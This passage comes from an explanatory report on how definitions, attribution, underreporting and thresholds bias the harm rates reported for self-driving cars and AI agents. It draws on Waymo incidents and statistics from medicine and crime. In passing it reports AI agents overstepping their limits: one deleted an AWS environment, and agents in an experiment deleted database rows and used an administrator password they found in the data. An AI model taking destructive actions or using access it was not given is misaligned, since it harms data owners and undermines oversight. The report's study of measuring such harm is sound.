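On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles found "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) confirms that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them.

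Waymo said that the Route 101 event involved no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The DMV described a pattern that earlier fixes had not stopped. In June, Waymo had told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times.

None of this changes the 82 percent. The numerator leaves out these events because none of them was a crash, and the denominator leaves out the freeway miles because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. The low crash rate is therefore compatible with the DMV's finding, since a car that enters a work zone endangers the people working there even if it doesn't hit them.

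Other harms can also occur without a collision. The US Department of Transportation has urged developers to stop driverless cars from getting in the way of police, fire trucks and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. If a stopped car delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death will not appear in any crash rate.

The rate of events such as driving into a closed work zone needs a different measure of exposure. Suppose driverless cars covered 5 million freeway miles, came to 2,000 closed work zones and entered 15 of them. That is three entries per million miles, which sounds rare, but it is also about one entry for every 133 closed work zones the cars came to. The rate per work zone is more useful to a road crew that wants to know whether an approaching car will stop.

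The same applies to agents that can delete data. If the agent in the first example had access to a live database in only 2,000 of its 20,000 sessions, and all ten harms were deletions of live data, the harm rate would be 0.05 percent of all sessions but 0.5 percent of sessions with that access. A company deciding whether to grant that access more often should use the higher figure.

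## How definitions bias an estimated harm rate

A company with a sensible measure of exposure can still get its harm rate badly wrong, because many failures never reach the numerator. The rate it reports is the product of four numbers:

reported harm rate = true failure rate × share above the threshold × capture probability × share attributed to the agent

The true failure rate is how often the agent's actions go wrong at all, for example per 10,000 changes. The share above the threshold is the fraction of those failures serious enough to count. The capture probability is the chance that such a failure is recorded, and the last factor is the fraction of recorded failures that someone attributes to the agent.

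These factors depend on one another, so each must describe only the failures left after the previous step. Suppose 20 of 100 failures are serious, and staff record 80 percent of the serious failures and 10 percent of the minor ones. The records then contain 16 serious failures. An analyst who instead used the overall recording rate of 24 percent in the formula would get about five.

Police records of road injuries have the same problem. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites research from Hong Kong in which police recorded 58 to 60 percent of crashes that required hospital care, but only about a third when the victims were children or cyclists. In Hyderabad, 2.3 percent of non-fatal outpatient injuries were reported to the police. Attribution probably depends on severity too, since a company is more likely to investigate the cause of a long outage than a short one.

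### Agents and people in one company's records

Suppose a company's agents and its engineers each make 10,000 similar changes, and staff record every failure above the threshold.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 80 |
| Failures above the threshold | 20 | 16 |
| Recorded failures above the threshold | 20 | 16 |
| Attributed to whoever made the change | 5 | 16 |

Agents fail 1.25 times as often as people (100 / 80), but their reported harm rate is only 0.31 times as high (5 / 16). If the company records the other 15 agent failures as human error, following the "user error" argument, the ratio falls to 0.16 (5 / 31), and agents look six times as safe as people. The company's total of 36 serious failures is still correct, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake.

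Experiments confirm that people's judgements of cause depend on who acted. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave participants a story in which a user told an AI system to make money and the system hacked bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. When the user had also told the AI to do the hacking, they rated the AI's role at 62 and the user's at 82.

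Kiro's deletion of the AWS environment resembles the first story, because the agent chose the method. Most participants would presumably have blamed Kiro more than Amazon did. But when Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the human and the AI, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when the action was the same.

The direction of the bias is therefore hard to predict. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes one driving study in which people blamed the automated driver less when both it and a human had made errors, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. Carro and Lagnado's participants were members of the public, and engineers reviewing their own company's outages might judge differently.

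### When publicity reverses the bias

Press interest in AI can bias public counts in the opposite direction. Suppose ten of the 20 serious agent failures become public, but only two of the 16 serious human failures, and everyone attributes them correctly. The public ratio of agent to human failures is then 5, while the company's records gave 0.31. The two sources differ by a factor of 16 although they describe the same failures.

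The two biases can also cancel. If only a quarter of the disclosed agent failures are attributed to the agent, the expected public counts are 2.5 and 2, which gives the true ratio of 1.25. An analyst who saw only those counts could not tell that the ratio was correct only because the biases cancelled.

### When an undercount cancels

Some analysts accept an incomplete count because they think a constant undercount does no harm in comparisons. This is correct for ratios under one condition, which follows from the formula:

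reported ratio = true ratio × (share of agent failures counted / share of human failures counted)

If the company counts only 10 percent of each group's failures, it gets ten for agents and eight for people. The ratio is still 1.25, but the difference shrinks from 20 failures to two, so a manager who used these figures to estimate how many extra failures agents cause would get a tenth of the true number.

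A simulation in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* tested this condition. When infections were equally likely to be detected in vaccinated and unvaccinated people and there were no false positives, the estimated odds ratio was 1.01 to 1.03 times the true one. When 97.5 percent of infections were detected among the vaccinated and 92.5 percent among the unvaccinated, the estimate was typically 1.09 times the true value. Swapping the two percentages lowered it to 0.96 times. These errors are small because the gap in detection is small. In the company's records, the gap is between 25 and 100 percent.

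Equal capture is not enough if the count also includes false positives, such as the Swedish television season that a person deleted and newspapers attributed to an agent. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* gives the standard formula:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases the count includes, and specificity is the share of other cases it leaves out. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* gives an example of two groups of 5,000 people, where 10 percent of one group and 5 percent of the other have a medical event. If sensitivity were 90 percent and specificity 95 percent in both groups, researchers would observe a ratio of 1.46 between the two event rates instead of the true ratio of 2.

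False positives matter more when real cases are rare. If reviewers wrongly marked 0.1 percent of harmless changes as serious failures, they would add about ten to each group. The count of serious failures would rise from 20 to 30 for agents and from 16 to 26 for people, and the ratio would fall from 1.25 to 1.15.

### Why capture rarely stays constant

A company can compare failures across years only if it counts the same share of them each year. Crime statistics don't always meet this condition. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (Brame, Turner and Paternoster, 2012) examines police figures from ten cities in North Carolina. In Charlotte, recorded burglaries fell by 13 percent, from 7,305 in 2010 to 6,352 in 2011. But in a national survey of victims, the share who said they had told the police also fell, from 58.8 to 52.0 percent, so part of the drop in Charlotte may reflect less reporting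 rather than fewer burglaries.

Brame and colleagues divided each year's police counts by the range of plausible reporting rates and made a small correction for burglaries that police file under a more serious crime. They estimated 11,742 to 13,396 actual burglaries in 2010 and about 11,500 to 13,200 in 2011. Burglary in Charlotte could therefore have fallen by as much as 14 percent or risen by as much as 13 percent.

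In Asheville, recorded burglaries rose from 457 to 555. The estimated ranges for the true number were 735 to 838 and 1,004 to 1,156. These do not overlap, so burglary there almost certainly increased, assuming that each city's reporting rate was within the survey's national margin of error, which may not be true. But a change in the count can be informative even when reporting is imperfect, provided it is too large to be plausibly explained by a change in the share of incidents recorded.

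Wider adoption of agents can by itself change the capture probability. Suppose engineers run a million agent sessions in the first year, with 1,000 failures, and report 40 percent of the failures. The next year the engineers do the same, and office staff run another million sessions, also with 1,000 failures, but report only 10 percent. The true rate is one failure per 1,000 sessions in both years, but the reported rate falls 38 percent, from 0.4 to 0.25 per 1,000, because office staff report a smaller share of their failures.

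New reporting rules can suddenly change a recorded injury rate. Türkiye's recorded rate of workplace injuries had fallen to 627 per 100,000 by 2012, when the country passed a new safety law. *Asymmetric impact of the 2012 Occupational Health and Safety Law* estimates that the rate immediately rose 584 per 100,000 above its earlier trend. A safety law is unlikely to have nearly doubled injuries at once, so most of the jump probably came from better recording. *Occupational injury and illness* (Wiatrowski, 2004) explains that a 2002 change in the US definitions of recordable injuries made it difficult to compare old and new figures.

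A change in severity guidance can make harm rates from before and after it incomparable, even if staff record the same events. British police officers used to judge for themselves whether a road injury was "serious" or "slight". In many forces, officers now choose the injuries from a list, and software assigns the severity. According to the Department for Transport's *Guide to severity adjustments for reported road casualties Great Britain*, early analysis suggested that the switch had added 5 to 15 percent to the national total of serious injuries.

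The effect varied among forces. Recorded serious injuries rose markedly in London but were more stable in Durham, where the old method was already similar to the new one. The department now publishes adjusted figures, which estimate how many injuries would have been recorded as serious if every force had used the new method. A company that changes its severity levels could do the same, but would need detailed records of its old incidents. The adjustment can also fail. Data from Northamptonshire affected the British model so much that statisticians treated the force as if it had not switched methods.

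### How a moving threshold creates a trend

Raising a threshold can make agents look safer without preventing any failures. The table extends the earlier example by counting failures that last at least a given length of time.

| Shortest failure counted | Agents, per 10,000 changes | People, per 10,000 changes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any length | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| 10 minutes | 20 | 16 | 1.25 |
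| 2 hours | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |

If the company raises its threshold from ten minutes to two hours in January, its reported harm rate for agents falls by 85 percent. Agents also go from looking worse than people to looking better, because a larger share of their failures is short.

A severity threshold can become easier to reach even when its wording stays the same. Suppose a company gives its highest severity level to any failure that affects at least 10,000 customers. Each year it has 30 failures, of which ten affect 5 percent of customers, ten affect 10 percent and ten affect 20 percent. Ten failures a year reach the top level when the company has 60,000 customers, and 20 do when it has grown to 120,000. The extra harm is real because more people are affected, but it comes from the company's growth and not from agents failing more often.

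Publishing rates at several thresholds, as in the table, would reveal both problems, but the company would have to do the work of recording the duration and reach of small failures. The counts at high thresholds may also be too small to compare. With three failures against six, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.08 to 2.3. A company could still advertise only the most favorable row, so it should choose the thresholds before it sees the results.

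### When a few events cause most of the loss

The rate of severe events says little about the expected loss if a few of those events are enormous. Statisticians often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution. For losses above $10,000, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* dollars is:

P(loss > x) = (10,000 / x)^α

The smaller the exponent α, the more common enormous losses are. The table compares three agents that cause losses above $10,000 equally often.

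| α | Chance that such a loss exceeds $1 million | Average loss | Share of the total from the worst 1% of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | $20,000 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | $30,000 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 1 in 160 | $110,000 | 66% |

All three agents have the same harm rate, but the third costs 5.5 times as much as the first. Its owner might not notice for years, because the worst 1 percent of losses account for most of the long-run cost, and if the agent causes five losses a year, there is a 95 percent chance that none of the worst occur in a given year.

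Public data cannot show which row is closest to real agents. Kumar and colleagues excluded financial losses from their analysis of the Agent Incident Registry because too few sources reported them. A company can supplement its harm rate with its total loss, its largest single loss, and a rough estimate of what its worst near misses would have cost.

### Bounds for contested labels

When people disagree about the cause of some failures, an analyst can calculate the harm rate twice, once with every contested failure attributed to the agent and once with none. In the company's records, 15 failures are contested. If people caused all 15, the ratio of agent to human failures is 5 / 31, or 0.16. If agents caused them all, it is 20 / 16, or 1.25. The records therefore do not show whether agents or people fail more often.

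Statisticians call a harm rate partially identified when the data only limit it to a range. Leaving out the contested cases gives a single value but can hide the uncertainty. In the Agent Incident Registry, excluding them changes the share of agent-acted records with realized harm only from 33 to 32 percent, although the bounds run from 27 to 42 percent.

Failures that nobody recorded are harder to bound. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that even a database that wrongly counts some incidents is probably a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because underreporting is common. But lower bounds on two totals don't show which total is larger. If agents caused at least five failures and people at least 16, agents could still have caused more.

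An upper bound requires some limit on how much is missing. *Changes-in-Changes for Ordered Choice Models with Underreporting* (2024) develops bounds for estimating the effects of policies and shows that these bounds become uninformative if underreporting has no limit. The limit could come from a survey, as in the burglary study, or from capture-recapture. If a company has recorded 16 agent failures and is confident that it captures at least half, the true number is between 16 and 32, though that range is only as reliable as the evidence that the company captures at least half.

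### Definitions fixed in advance

Choosing a definition after seeing the data lets an analyst pick the one that gives the most convenient result. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) show how much this choice can matter. They gave small AI models tasks such as freeing disk space, then checked what data had been permanently lost. They had publicly registered their main definition of loss before the experiment.

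Kaya and colleagues compared agents that had broad access with agents whose accounts had only limited permissions. For the database system MariaDB, the results depended on whether losing a backup copy of a table counted:

| Definition of loss | Broad access | Limited permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Any protected row, including those in the backup copy | 16.7% of trials | 9.5% of trials |
| Original rows only | 8.3% of trials | 9.0% of trials |

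Limiting permissions reduced losses by 43 percent under the registered definition but did not reduce them at all under the other. The limited accounts could not delete whole tables, which mainly protected the backup, but they could still delete individual rows. Kaya and colleagues report both results and label the second as an analysis they added later, so readers can see that they did not choose the definition to suit the result.

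A definition fixed early may miss something important. Kaya and colleagues planned to test whether agents would use an administrator's password they found in the data, but their registered measure covered only one task. No agent used the password in any of that task's 288 trials. When they later checked all 4,032 main trials with limited permissions, they found 24 in which an agent used it. A company should therefore keep its original definition for the main figure and report later discoveries separately. The models in this experiment were much weaker than the best current ones, so the percentages may not apply to those, but the choice of definition would matter for any model.

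### Reviewers who do not know who acted

Medical researchers often use blinding, which means that the people who assess patients aren't told which treatment each patient received. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies of its effects. In trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors, the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were about 14 percent more favourable to the treatment.

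Blinding matters most when the outcome requires judgement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found that unblinded assessment exaggerated benefits for subjective outcomes (a ratio of odds ratios of 0.64, where 1 means no bias). It found almost no effect in studies that combined subjective and objective outcomes (1.01). An assessor can establish objectively that a database disappeared, but deciding whether an agent caused the loss often requires judgement.

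A company could replace "agent" and "engineer" with "operator" in each incident file and remove product names. Reviewers would then judge how severe the failure was and whether it would have happened without the operator's action. Someone else would add the operator's identity afterwards.

Hiding from reviewers whether the operator was an agent takes staff time, and it may not work if 200 commands in a minute make the answer obvious. Removing the timing could hide evidence that the reviewers need. The benefit is also uncertain. *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial’s safety results* reports that a second, central review in a large stroke trial left the main safety result unchanged. The central reviewers agreed closely with local doctors about diagnoses but less well about causes. A company with a limited budget should therefore reserve blind review for disputes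 about cause and for failures close to a severity threshold.

### Auditing a random sample of logs

Auditors can measure the missing factors directly, but serious failures are rare, so a simple random sample has to be large. In the company's example, reviewers who read 500 of the 10,000 agent-made changes would expect to find only one of the 20 serious failures. Reading all 10,000 at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours.

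Triggers like those in the hospital studies reduce the time an audit takes. Suppose someone restored a backup or reversed the change in 400 of 10,000 cases. Reviewers read all 400 and find 15 serious failures. They also read a random fifth of the other 9,600 changes and find one more, which represents about five. The estimated total is 20, and the work takes 580 hours. But the estimate for the unflagged changes is imprecise because it is based on one failure, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the total runs from 16 to about 43.

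The company's records attributed only five failures to agents, about a quarter of the estimated total. The company should audit its engineers' changes in the same way, because the comparison depends on counting the same share of each group's failures.

A company that cannot afford a full audit can still calculate how much less likely it would have to be to count agents' failures than people's for its conclusion to change. This is a simple form of quantitative bias analysis, which recalculates a result under different assumptions about error. The reported ratio of agents' serious failures per change to people's was 0.31, so agents' true rate is higher than people's if the company is less than 31 percent as likely to count a serious failure when an agent caused it as when a person did. To check this, the company could take a random sample of known failures from each group and look up how many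 it had recorded under the right cause.
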